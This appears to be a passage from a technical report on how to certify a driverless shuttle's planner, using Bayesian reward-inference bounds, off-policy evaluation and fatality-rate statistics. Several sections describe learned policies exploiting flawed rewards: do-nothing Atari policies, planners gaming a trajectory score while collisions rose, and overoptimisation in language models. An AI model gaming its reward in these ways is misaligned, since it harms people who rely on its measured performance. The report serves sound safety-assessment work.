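The VaR bound ranks the policies correctly. The worst-case bound uses only how often each feature occurs, such as being in a given lane or in a collision, and takes the largest difference from the demonstration. Because the demonstrator changed lanes at random, the safe policy's preference for the right lane produced a larger difference than the other policies' collisions did. The VaR bound avoids this mistake because the softmax model uses the demonstrator's choices, and steering around cars is strong evidence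 that the reward penalizes collisions.

The same calculation can improve a policy. In a small grid, one demonstration showed that red cells were worse than white ones but not how much worse. The policy for the most likely reward treated red cells as only slightly worse. Brown and Niekum then changed the policy one cell at a time, each time making the change that most reduced the 0.99-VaR. The resulting policy avoided red cells in case they were very bad.

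### Bayesian REX: bounds from ranked demonstrations

Solving the task again for every sample is feasible in a grid but not with camera images. For an Atari video game, a single sample would take more than ten hours of training on a powerful graphics processor. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) introduces Bayesian Reward Extrapolation, or Bayesian REX, which removes the need to solve the task again for each sample.

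Bayesian REX differs mainly in its evidence, which is a set of demonstrations ranked from worse to better. The Bradley-Terry model supplies the likelihood. To test a candidate reward, the program adds up that reward over each demonstration and checks whether the totals agree with the ranking, so it never has to work out the best policy.

A second change makes each check very cheap. Before any sampling, a neural network learns to compress each screen image into 64 numbers, or features. It trains on the rankings and on side tasks that need no labels, such as predicting which action came between two images or how far apart in time they were. The network is then frozen, and the reward is a weighted sum of its features:

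R(s) = w · φ(s)

where φ(s) is the list of 64 features and w the list of weights. Adding up the features over a whole demonstration gives a fixed list Φ, so the demonstration's return under any weights is just w · Φ. MCMC now changes only 64 weights. With 12 demonstrations, which form 66 pairs, a laptop drew 100,000 samples in about five minutes.

To evaluate a policy, the program estimates the policy's expected feature totals once, multiplies them by every sampled w, sorts the resulting returns and takes the 5th percentile. This gives a lower bound on return, whereas the 2017 algorithm gave an upper bound on loss.

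Brown and colleagues tested the bounds on policies of known quality. They trained four policies, A to D, on the true game score, each for longer than the last, and added a fifth that never pressed a button. In Breakout they also evaluated a policy trained on the most probable learned reward.

| Game and policy | Mean predicted return | 95% lower bound | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider: policy A | 17.1 | 7.9 | 480.6 |
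| Beam Rider: policy D | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,586.7 |
| Beam Rider: do nothing | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 |
| Breakout: policy A | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| Breakout: policy D | 13.9 | 6.2 | 41.2 |
| Breakout: trained on learned reward | 98.2 | −370.2 | 401.0 |
| Breakout: do nothing | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Seaquest: policy D | 55.8 | 25.3 | 887.6 |
| Seaquest: do nothing | 2,471.6 | 842.5 | 0 |

The bound was most useful in Beam Rider, a shooting game. A player who does nothing survives until the emulator stops the game after 99,994 steps. If a reward gives even a little for each step, the total becomes large, so the do-nothing policy had the highest predicted mean of the five policies. Other plausible rewards gave the same long game a very low total, and this risk was visible in the 5th percentile but not in the mean.

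In Breakout, where the player breaks bricks with a ball, the bound gave two misleading results. The do-nothing policy never released the ball, yet its bound of 1.0 was better than the 0.5 of policy A, which scored points. The best policy by far, with a score of 401, had the worst bound. Brown and colleagues suggest this is because the best demonstration had scored only 32, so no demonstration showed whether breaking the upper rows of bricks was good. They then added two runs to the ranked demonstrations, one of the high-scoring policy at the top and one of the do-nothing policy at the bottom. This raised the high-scoring policy's bound to 289.1 and lowered the do-nothing policy's to −13.5.

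The bound fails most clearly in Seaquest, a submarine game. The do-nothing policy scored no points, but its bound was more than 30 times higher than any trained policy's. Almost all the sampled rewards gave long games high returns, so taking a pessimistic percentile made no difference. Adding one ranked demonstration of doing nothing lowered the bound to −578.2. The repairs in both games worked because the researchers already knew which policy was exploiting the reward. An assessor of the shuttle's new planner would have to think of the loophole before anyone could add a demonstration of it.

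Game length distorted the bounds in other tests too. One of the researchers played Space Invaders in several deliberately odd styles. Hiding behind a shelter scored nothing but had a bound of 39.0, while shooting only the aliens in alternate columns scored 315 and had a bound of 25.9. When the comparison covered only the first 600 steps of each game, the order reversed. In Enduro, a racing game, the order of the bounds was correct for all four styles of play, with ramming other cars last.

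### What the bound takes as given

Brown and colleagues describe their bounds as "only safe with respect to the assumptions that we make" and list three assumptions: good pre-training of the features, MCMC that explores the posterior quickly, and accurate preferences. The rankings in their Atari tests came from the true game scores, so the preferences were perfect. People who rank shuttle trips would disagree with each other and make mistakes.

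The assumption about features is the hardest to check. If none of the 64 numbers measures how close the shuttle passes to a cyclist, no choice of weights can penalise a close pass, and nothing in the posterior indicates that a feature is missing. Brown and colleagues leave detecting missing features to future work.

The bound also treats the policy's feature totals as exact, although they are estimates. In the Atari tests, the program ran each policy 100 times in the emulator and averaged the features. The percentile therefore covers uncertainty about the reward but not about what happens when the policy runs. On the shuttle's route, an event that happens on one trip in a thousand has about a 90% chance of never occurring in 100 test trips. Its average would then be zero, so even a very large penalty for it would not change the bound.

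Running the policy is a problem for an operator whose new planner has never carried a passenger, because the 100 trips would have to take place in a simulator or on the road. The operator could instead estimate the feature totals by reweighting the old planner's logs, but the importance weights over 100 decisions would cause the same loss of precision that limits HCOPE. The 2017 algorithm similarly needs either a model of how situations follow one another or enough simulated practice to learn the Q-values.

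### Asking for the right demonstrations

If a bound is too loose, more demonstrations can tighten it, and some help more than others. In *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019) calculate the VaR of the loss for each possible starting situation. The robot requests a demonstration from the situation with the highest VaR, updates the posterior and repeats until the highest VaR falls below a chosen threshold. In a highway simulator, the requests shifted towards rarer situations as the robot received more demonstrations.

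In one of their tasks, the bound also has a physical unit. A robot had to learn where a person wanted a vase or a spoon on a cluttered table. The researchers measured loss as the distance between the robot's placement and the one each sampled reward preferred, so the threshold was a distance too. Averaged over 100 trials with simulated demonstrators, the 0.95-VaR stayed above the actual worst placement error. This worked because placing an object, unlike driving through traffic, is a single decision with an obvious measure of error.

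Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, identify a weakness in the selection rule. A high loss from one starting situation may come from a bad choice several steps later, so learning the right action at the start may not help. Their own rule requests a demonstration in the situation where it should reveal most about whether the policy's actions are close to optimal. This rule has the first guarantee of its kind for demonstrators who make mistakes: after a finite expected number of requests, the policy is "probably approximately correct", meaning that its expected return is within ε of the best possible with probability at least 1 − δ.

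The guarantee has limited practical use. For a grid of 100 cells with four moves, ε = δ = 0.1, c = 4 and a discount factor of 0.9, the formula allows more than a trillion requests. In an experiment on grids of that size, a variant of the method that favors frequently visited cells reached the target by the 50th request. The probability in the guarantee is taken over the posterior, so it is a credible statement rather than a confidence statement. The guarantee also assumes that the engineers know c and exactly how the world responds to each action.

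### When are there enough demonstrations?

Trinh, Chen and Brown (2024), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the VaR bound as a rule for when to stop collecting data. They first give the loss a scale that doesn't depend on the units of the reward:

normalised loss = (V* − V^π) / (V* − V^random)

where V*, V^π and V^random are the returns of the best policy, the robot's policy and a policy that acts at random. A perfect policy scores 0 and one no better than random scores 1. The robot reports that it has enough demonstrations once the 95% confidence bound on the VaR of this figure falls below a threshold between 0.1 and 0.5.

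Trinh and colleagues compared this rule with two simpler ones. One stops when new demonstrations no longer change the policy, and the other when the policy matches a held-out set of demonstrations. In a grid world and a driving task, the VaR rule was almost always right about whether the robot's loss was below the threshold, and it needed at least 25% fewer demonstrations than the held-out rule. Older Hoeffding-style bounds would have needed between about 65,000 and 3.7 million demonstrations, depending on the method and the threshold.

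The rule tolerated some error by the demonstrator. The robot declared itself ready too early in fewer than 5% of cases as long as less than about 20% of the demonstrations were suboptimal. In a study with 11 people, 14% of demonstrations in the grid world and 8% in the driving task were suboptimal, even though the participants knew the reward or had designed it themselves. The VaR rule needed demonstrations in fewer situations than either alternative. Participants also gave its policies higher average ratings, but the difference was not statistically significant.

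The scale is easy to read, but its reference point is easy for a vehicle to beat. A shuttle that chose its actions at random would soon crash, and a policy can meet a threshold of 0.1 with a tenth of the random policy's loss. Trinh and colleagues also bound the percentage improvement over an existing policy, which is closer to the choice between the shuttle's old and new planners. However, this percentage is calculated by dividing by the old policy's return, so adding a constant to every reward changes the percentage without changing which policy is better.

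### How well calibrated are the posteriors?

Every bound in this section depends on a posterior, and errors in the posterior carry over to the bound. A posterior is calibrated if its 90% intervals contain the true value about 90% of the time. Methods fast enough for large tasks have not always produced calibrated posteriors. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) measured calibration for its own method, QVIRL, and two others.

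QVIRL avoids both the long MCMC runs and the repeated solving of the task. It trains a neural network to output a bell-curve distribution over the optimal Q-values, and then recovers the rewards in one step:

R(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − γ × (expected value of the best Q* in the next situation)

Going from Q-values to rewards takes a subtraction, whereas going the other way means solving the task. The researchers generated 100 random 8×8 grids, gave each method five short demonstrations and counted how often the true reward of a cell lay inside the method's 90% interval:

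| Method | True reward inside the 90% interval |
|---|---|
| QVIRL | 90.1% |
| ValueWalk (MCMC, slow) | 88.8% |
| AVRIL (an older fast method) | 52.1% |

An assessor relying on AVRIL's 90% intervals would have been misled almost half the time, with no warning in the output. QVIRL's intervals come close to the stated rate, but the test covers the reward of one cell at a time. A VaR bound depends on the worst few percent of whole-policy returns, and QVIRL was weaker there. Bajgar and colleagues had each method choose a policy to do well on average across the worst 10% of the posterior. On a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is the best policy for the true reward, ValueWalk's policy averaged 62.1 in those cases and QVIRL's averaged 49.7.

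The truly optimal policy averaged −4.1 by the same measure. The demonstrations covered at most 25 of the 64 cells, and the optimal policy didn't avoid the others, where the posterior still allowed negative rewards. As with the high-scoring Breakout policy, a policy can get a poor bound because it goes where no demonstrator went, even if it performs well.

QVIRL also learned to play Pong and Space Invaders from screen images, scoring about as well as a leading method that gives no posterior. The researchers could check its reward intervals only in the grids, where they knew the true rewards and MCMC was fast enough to provide a reference.

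## What does a bound on learned reward say about harm?

Even if the posterior is well calibrated, it gives a bound in units of reward, while the shuttle's acceptance criterion is in injuries per million trips. Comparing them requires the conversion h, which gives the highest rate of harm compatible with a given score. Whether a usable h exists depends on how the reward accounts for harm and how hard the engineers have optimised the policy for that reward.

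### Converting a score into injuries

Brown and Niekum's bound of 0.94 on policy loss in the grid worlds depends on how they scaled the reward weights, so it is not the rate of any event. In a driving task with the same scaling, where collisions carried half the total weight and caused all the loss, 0.94 would correspond to 1.88 discounted time steps in collision. If collisions carried a tenth of the weight, it would correspond to 9.4, close to the maximum of 10 for a car that is always in collision.

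A conversion does exist if someone knows what an injury costs. Suppose that no trip can score above 1 and that an injury takes at least C off that maximum. If a share p of trips injure someone, the expected return is at most 1 − pC, so a lower bound L gives

p ≤ (1 − L) / C = h(L)

On HCOPE's scale from 0 to 1, C cannot exceed 1. A bound of 0.90 is compatible with an injury on one trip in ten, because the 0.10 shortfall could come from injuries or from slow, jerky rides. A limit of one injury per million trips would require L = 0.999999, but the shuttle's ordinary trips score only about 0.91.

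The operator could instead leave the scores unscaled and subtract 1,000,000 for an injury. A bound of 0.90 would then limit injuries to one in 10 million trips. But the penalty also makes the range of possible returns a million times wider, and Hoeffding's margin grows in proportion. Even with 200,000 trips driven by the new planner itself, the margin would be about 2,700 instead of 0.003, and the limit would be about 2,700 injuries per million trips. With a heavy penalty, proving that the score is high becomes as hard as proving that injuries are rare.

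### How large is the penalty for a collision?

Suppose the new planner has a collision on one trip in 100,000. If the learned penalty for a collision is 100, this risk lowers the expected return by only 0.001, which a slightly smoother ride can offset. If the right penalty is 1,000,000, the same risk lowers the return by 10, far more than any improvement in ride quality could offset. A bound calculated with the learned penalty can therefore be valid and still favour a planner that nobody should deploy.

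Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, express such a penalty in physical terms. They compare the returns of a successful trip, a parked vehicle and a drive that crashes halfway, and calculate the crash rate at which driving has the same average return as staying parked. If the three returns are 1, 0 and −99, that rate is one crash in 100 trips. For a rate of one crash in a million trips, the crash would have to score −999,999. Doubling all three returns, or adding the same amount to each, leaves that rate unchanged, so the test does not depend on the reward's arbitrary units.

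Knox and colleagues tested nine hand-written rewards from published research on driving. Seven scored a crash higher than staying parked. Even under the strictest reward, driving scored higher than staying parked at a crash rate about 2,000 times a rough estimate for legally drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the United States. One of the nine was for a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

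Learning the reward from preferences would not necessarily fix this. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if one drive scores 14 points higher than another, annotators will pick the lower-scoring drive only about once in a million comparisons. Whether the penalty for a crash is 100 or 1,000,000, they will practically always pick the drive without a crash. These comparisons therefore cannot distinguish the two penalties, and the choice between them depends on the prior. Comparisons between small risks would be more informative, but annotators cannot see from a recording how likely a crash was.

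The prior can be badly wrong about the size of the collision penalty. Brown and Niekum's driving simulator used six reward features, five for the lanes and one for collisions, and a uniform prior over the normalised weights. Under that prior, the probability that the collision penalty is at least 100 times all the lane weights combined is about 1 in 20 billion. The probability that it is at least a million times as large is less than 1 in 10³⁰. Even if a better prior left 4% of the posterior on severe penalties, they might not affect a 0.95-VaR bound, which leaves out the worst 5%.

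### Hazards missing from the reward

The same simulator recorded whether the car was tailgating, but the reward had no feature for it, so tailgating did not lower a policy's reward. If the true expected return is w·Φ + u·Ψ, where Ψ counts the hazards that the features leave out, the posterior covers only uncertainty about w. More demonstrations can therefore tighten the bound even when u·Ψ is large.

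Current driving systems have gaps of this kind. *AXE* (2026), a technical report on an entry in a simulated driving challenge, discloses that the labels for training the planner omit the state of traffic lights, so the planner can drive through a red one. The criteria for choosing a trajectory also omit ride comfort. An assessor who reads this can ask for a separate check on red lights, but a gap that the developers have not noticed gets no such check.

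### Different rewards behind the same driving

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, describe exactly which changes to a reward leave the ranking of all policies intact. One is multiplying it by a positive number. Another is moving reward between the possible next situations without changing its average. The third, potential shaping, assigns a number Φ(s) to every situation and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ to

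R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a trip, the Φ subtracted at each step cancels the Φ added at the step before. If Φ is zero at the end of the trip, only −Φ at the start remains, and it is the same for every policy. A shaping term can therefore raise every policy's return by 5 without changing which policy is best. Under the softmax model, the term cannot be detected from demonstrations, however many there are. A lower bound on return rises by the same 5, but a bound on policy loss does not change, because the best policy's return also rises by 5.

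If the softmax model is right, unlimited data identify the correct ranking of policies, but small errors in the model can prevent this. Skalse and Abate measure the difference between two rewards on a scale from 0, when they rank policies identically, to 1, and describe 0.5 as the distance between nearly unrelated rewards. They prove that if the program uses the wrong discount factor, however slight the error, it can infer a reward at least 0.5 from the true one. When the assumed factor is γ₁ and the true one is γ₂, shaping terms no longer cancel, so (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′) remains at every step, and this can be very large if Φ is. Errors in the assumptions about how the road and traffic respond have a similar effect.

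In this theory, errors in c, the trust in the demonstrator, are harmless, but Brown and Niekum found that setting c too high made their bounds too optimistic. The theory assumes that the program has the demonstrator's whole policy and that this policy is softmax for some value of c. Brown and Niekum had a limited number of demonstrations from someone who sometimes acted at random, as an assessor will.

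The theorems describe worst cases, and Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the set of candidate rewards could rule some of them out, provided the true reward stays in the set. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) also proves that tiny modelling errors can cause large reward errors, but it reaches a more optimistic conclusion when the human's choice probabilities satisfy a condition called log-concavity. The reward error is then at most proportional to the modelling error. In the paper's experiments, the inferred reward consistently improved as the model came closer to real behaviour. Engineers therefore have a good reason to improve their models of drivers, but an assessor still can't tell how large the remaining error is for a particular shuttle, since nobody can observe the true reward to compare.

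### What optimisation does to the errors

Training makes reward errors worse because it selects whatever scores highest. Suppose that 1,000 manoeuvres are equally good and that the learned reward for each has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest score will be too high by about 3.2 on average. High-confidence off-policy evaluation (HCOPE) would then correctly certify a high score that is partly error.

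The most precise measurements of this effect come from language models. In 2023, Gao and colleagues found that as training moved a model further from its starting point, its true reward rose at first and later fell. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the role of data. They measure the distance from the starting policy by the Kullback-Leibler divergence K, which is the average logarithm of the new policy's importance weight over its own outputs. With M preference comparisons, they prove that the gain in true reward is at most

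σ √( 2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)} )

where σ is the spread of true rewards and p is the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Beyond a divergence of roughly ln(pM), further optimisation cannot raise this ceiling and risks exploiting errors.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of human judgement and trained smaller models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, to imitate it using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Peak true reward grew roughly with the square root of ln M, as predicted, so at p = 1, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the ceiling by only about 37%. The theory assumes that true rewards follow a bell curve, and nobody has shown that they do for driving.

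In *Beyond the Benchmark*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) adapted a publicly released driving planner to a new vehicle, first by imitating human drivers and then by reinforcement learning on a hand-written score for each planned trajectory. Reinforcement learning raised the average score from 0.784 to 0.809, but collisions in simulated driving rose from 7.8% to 12.2% of test events.

The planner plots a path several seconds ahead, but the vehicle follows only about the first half-second before planning again. The start of each plan was about 0.7 metres per second too fast, and the vehicle repeated this error at every replan. The score hardly reflected this error. When Zhu and colleagues sped up the start of recorded human trajectories by one metre per second, the average score changed by less than 0.001. Applying the same score to the path the vehicle actually followed, instead of the planned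 path, reduced collisions to 2.6%.

The test had only 90 four-second events, so the increase was from 7 collisions to an average of about 11 over three training runs. Half of the events were ones that the original planner had failed. On a public benchmark, the same training step reduced collisions from 4.4% to 3.1%. Optimising an imperfect score does not always make driving more dangerous, but a rising score is no evidence that driving has become safer.

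Results with learned driving scores are mixed too. *DriveReward* (2026) reports that training on its learned reward model improved safety but slightly reduced efficiency. *Improving While Deployed* (2026) tested a planner trained against a frozen learned scorer. The planner succeeded in 77.34% of difficult scenarios, only slightly more than the 75.30% for plain imitation. The paper suggests that the planner may have drifted away from the data on which the scorer was trained. *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies two loopholes in a score based on human raters' preferred trajectories. The score checks a planned path only at three and five seconds, so the path can deviate in between. It also counts only the best match among up to three rated trajectories, so a planner can learn to match whichever is easiest. The version used for training checks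 the path every second and averages over the raters' trajectories.

If the model and prior are right, a 95% credible bound remains valid even for a policy that engineers chose by searching the same posterior, because the posterior depends on the demonstrations and not on the policy. HCOPE's confidence bound loses its guarantee when engineers choose the policy using the same logs. The credible bound doesn't protect against an error shared by all the plausible rewards, as in Seaquest, where almost every sampled reward overrated doing nothing. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains policies against every reward that is sufficiently correlated with the true one, which covers more kinds of error, but someone still has to justify the assumed correlation.

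Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent that optimises a fixed, imperfect reward over outcomes will cause a catastrophe, while random behaviour would be safe and limited optimisation would be useful. A planner that chooses between waiting and passing has far fewer ways to exploit its reward than the agents in their theory. Still, a reward error too small to matter with one shuttle planner can matter with a successor that optimises the reward harder, so evidence that the reward worked well with the old planner does not carry over to the new one.

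### Joining the two bounds

HCOPE handles uncertainty about what happens on the road, and posterior methods handle uncertainty about the reward. An operator could combine them in three steps:

1. Use the demonstrations to find a set of rewards that holds 97.5% of the posterior, and put them all on a common scale.
2. For each reward in the set, calculate an HCOPE lower bound from separate logs, with δ = 0.025.
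3. Report the lowest of these bounds.

Let R* be the demonstrator's true reward. The reported figure can be too high only if R* lies outside the set or the HCOPE bound for R* is too high. The probability of at least one of these errors is at most 0.025 + 0.025 = 0.05, whether or not they are related. The operator does not need a Bonferroni correction for the thousands of rewards in the set, because only the bound for R* has to be right, and the lowest bound cannot be higher than that one.

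The sum adds a frequentist error rate to a Bayesian posterior probability, though. The posterior's 0.025 is an error rate only when averaged over hypothetical demonstrators whose rewards are drawn from the prior and who choose by the softmax formula. For the operator's actual drivers, the set might contain R* far less than 97.5% of the time. If it contained R* only half the time, the combined guarantee would fall from 95% to 47.5%. If R* includes a hazard that the features leave out, the set never contains R*, so there is no guarantee.

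Brown and colleagues aim for a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ for the demonstrator's true reward, R*, which is what an assessor would want. A posterior percentile provides this only if the posterior is calibrated for the actual demonstrator. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) offers an alternative that needs no prior. It estimates a policy's value under an inferred reward directly from behaviour, using weights to correct the model's predictions, but it still assumes that people choose by a softmax formula. Even a perfect bound under R* would leave out the wishes of the cyclists the demonstrating drivers passed, because R* describes only what those drivers wanted.

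### Scoring outcomes instead

The operator can avoid most of these problems by certifying the injury rate directly instead of the learned reward. HCOPE works with any computable return, so the operator can set the return to 1 − Y, where Y is 1 if a trip injures someone and 0 otherwise. The expected return is then the share of trips without an injury, and a lower bound L on it means that the injury rate is at most 1 − L. The conversion h needs no penalty and no model of human wishes.

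The engineers can still train the planner on a learned reward. Errors in that reward may make the planner worse, but they cannot make the bound wrong, because the certified claim no longer includes the learned reward. Knox and colleagues see no apparent way to check a learned reward without already knowing the true one, and they consider blind trust in it unacceptable for driving. A bound on injuries also answers this objection, because an outside party can verify an injury.

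The return should count safe trips, not injuries. If the new planner takes actions that never occur in the logs, importance weighting gives those trips no weight. With a return of 1 − Y, they count as injuries, so the bound is conservative. If the operator reweighted Y itself, they would count as harmless, and the estimated injury rate could be far too low.

Researchers already evaluate planners on outcomes like these. Zhu and colleagues counted at-fault collisions, departures from the road, rule violations and stalls separately, and so noticed that a better score came with more collisions. *CLEAR* (2026) trains a planner on a return that rewards progress along the route and subtracts penalties for collisions and for running red lights or stop signs. These events are all externally defined, but combining them into one return again requires choosing the penalties. A certified claim is clearer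 if each outcome has its own limit. With four limits, the operator could give each an error rate of 0.0125, so that all four hold together with 95% confidence.

Scoring outcomes instead of learned reward does not make the evidence easier to collect. The estimate still needs importance weights over 100 decisions, and injuries are so rare that a log may contain none.

### What outcome measures leave open

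Someone still has to define the outcomes. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that neither ISO 26262 nor SOTIF, a related standard for hazards that arise without a malfunction, defines safety in a form engineers could use as a driving reward. It also points out that a collision penalty alone treats a near miss the same as a wide, careful pass. The wording of the limit matters too, because a planner that brakes suddenly and gets hit from behind may still meet a limit that covers only at-fault collisions.

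A vehicle can also do well on one outcome by failing at another. When Zhu and colleagues skipped the imitation stage and applied their own reinforcement-learning method directly to the released planner, collisions fell to 0.7%, the lowest rate in their tests on the new vehicle's routes, but the car stalled in 14.1% of events. A shuttle that never leaves the depot would meet any limit on injuries, so the operator also needs a requirement for service, which is hard to write. Knox and colleagues compare a vehicle that stops halfway through every trip with one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Both cover half the distance on average, but passengers would much prefer the second.

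Comfort and courtesy are harder still to measure. A car that brakes late can frighten its passengers even if it stops in time, and collision counts don't record that fright. Passenger surveys could measure it, but people's reports of their own experience are biased. Breaking the law has consequences measured in different units, including fines, lost time and harm to other people. Knox and colleagues suggest converting everything into money. In 2020, the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $11.6 million. At that value, a smoother ride worth ten cents per trip would justify at most one extra death per 116 million trips. The figure is debatable, but a regulator can see it and reject it, whereas the same trade-off in a learned reward would be hidden in its weights.

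Preferences remain useful evidence for qualities like comfort and consideration. Passengers can judge which of two safe rides was more comfortable, and other road users can judge which was more considerate. The operator could use a learned reward to choose among planners that already meet the limits on harm. A mistake in the reward would then reduce comfort rather than cause injuries.

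## How much data would it take to show that serious harm is rare enough?

A log with no injuries can still support a limit on harm if it is long enough. The European Union's type-approval rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), give an indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation, or one per 10 million hours. They define a risk as unreasonable if it is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations.

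### The rule of three

Suppose that every trip has the same small probability p of a fatality and that trips are independent. The probability that n trips in a row pass without one is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−np). After n clean trips, an assessor can rule out any p that would have made such a record less than 5% likely. The largest p that remains satisfies

e^(−np) = 0.05, so p = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

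The logarithm is 2.996, or about 3, which gives the rule of three its name. The rule works for hours as well as trips. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 10⁻⁷ per hour, a fleet needs 3 × 10⁷ hours without a death. A thousand vehicles driving day and night would take 3.4 years. If one person died during the test, the fleet would need 4.7 × 10⁷ hours, or 5.4 years.

A fleet that meets the limit can still fail the test. If its true death rate is half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 30 million hours without a death. At a tenth of the limit, the chance is 74%.

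The general-purpose inequalities behind HCOPE need even more data. Bounding a probability at one in a million with Hoeffding's inequality takes 1.5 × 10¹² trips, because its margin, √(ln(20)/(2n)), has to shrink to 10⁻⁶. That is 500,000 times as many as the 3 million clean trips the exact calculation needs. The gap is so large because Hoeffding's inequality allows for outcomes as variable as a coin toss, whereas an event this rare hardly varies. The empirical Bernstein inequality, which uses the variance, needs about 8.6 million clean trips.

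From a clean record alone, no valid method can give a 95% upper limit lower than the rule of three does. If a method gave a limit below 3/n after n clean trips, the true probability of serious harm might lie between that limit and 3/n. A clean record would then occur more than 5% of the time, and the method's limit would be too low each time.

### What the shuttle's logs can support

The shuttle's trips last 15 minutes, so a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour is 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ per trip. Showing that a planner meets this limit takes 120 million trips without a death, 600 times as many as the operator has logged.

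The new planner has driven none of those trips. After importance weighting, the log is worth roughly 1,500 trips driven by the new planner. If nobody died on any of them, the rule of three would suggest a fatality rate below 0.2% per trip, which is nearly 80,000 times the limit. A guarantee would be much weaker than that estimate. In an HCOPE bound on the share of trips without a death, the square-root term of the Bernstein formula alone is about 0.07, so the operator could not guarantee a fatality rate below about 7% per trip.

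Injuries are more common than deaths, but the log is also too short to show that they are rare enough. Showing that the rate is below the illustrative limit of one injury per million trips would take 3 million trips without an injury. Even if the new planner had driven every trip in the log, the log would need to be 15 times as long.

### From aircraft software to driverless cars

Engineers first met this problem in aviation. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recall in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that their work on it began with requirements for failure probabilities below 10⁻⁹ per hour. By the rule of three, showing that a single system meets such a requirement would take about 340,000 years of operation without a failure.

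In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) used Bayesian inference to work out how much a period of safe operation should raise an assessor's confidence. They found that the flying done before an airliner's certification added almost nothing to that confidence. For example, if an assessor initially considers all failure rates equally plausible, the probability of surviving another s hours after t hours without a failure is t/(t + s). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another 1,000 is therefore only 50%.

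Butler and Finelli (1993) concluded in *The infeasibility of quantifying the reliability of life-critical real-time software* that statistical methods could not establish such reliability in practice. Their conclusion also covered fault-tolerant software, which is meant to keep working when one part fails.

Kalra and Paddock applied the argument to cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND. Road crashes in the United States were then killing about 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars 12.5 years at an average of 25 miles per hour around the clock. Detecting a fatality rate 20% below the human one would take more than 10 billion miles, a distance over which human drivers would kill well over 100 people. Kalra and Paddock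 concluded that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence of safety with respect to deaths and injuries.

Some engineers find these calculations simplistic. Replying to one of them in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Strigini (2025) defends the conclusion but agrees that its main assumption is normally wrong. The calculations assume that the vehicle, its surroundings and its pattern of use don't change, so that every mile is relevant to the next. Strigini still thinks they are worth doing, because a claim that fails under these ideal conditions is certainly too optimistic.

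### Starting from prior confidence

Before a vehicle carries anyone, its engineers analyse hazards, test components and review the design. Strigini and colleagues therefore ask how much safe driving adds to the confidence that this earlier work already supports. One way to answer is conservative Bayesian inference, which asks the assessor for only part of a prior. The assessor might state a probability θ that the fatality rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε, which is stricter than the limit λ. Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion. This prior puts probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above λ. After t hours without a death, the confidence that the rate is within the limit is

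θe^(−εt) / (θe^(−εt) + (1 − θ)e^(−λt))

Suppose the assessor starts out 90% sure that the rate is no higher than a goal of 10⁻⁸ per hour, a tenth of the limit. Reaching 95% confidence that the rate is within the limit takes 8.3 million hours instead of 30 million. If the assessor starts out only 50% sure, it takes 33 million hours, so the prior doesn't reduce the hours needed. If the goal is the same as the limit, confidence stays at its starting value, θ, however long the fleet drives.

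Even with the favourable prior, the assessor's confidence would rise only from 90% to 90.04% if the shuttle's new planner itself had driven all 50,000 logged hours without a death. Nearly all of that confidence would still come from the engineering work, and someone would have to justify the initial 90%. Strigini concludes that confidence after a period of safe operation "depends heavily" on confidence beforehand.

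### Counting smaller events

In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a response to the RAND report, Bishop (2016) proposes measuring crashes instead of deaths. About a million miles would be enough to show with 95% confidence that driverless cars crash no more often than human drivers, and 100 cars could cover that distance in a year. Bishop reasons that driverless cars will still have the seat belts and airbags that keep most crashes from becoming fatal.

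Near misses are even more common. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) recommends tracking them as early indicators, as aviation does, so that developers can correct the causes before anyone is hurt. For the shuttle, an event such as hard braking might occur on 2% of trips, and developers could estimate that rate reasonably well from a log of 1,500 trips.

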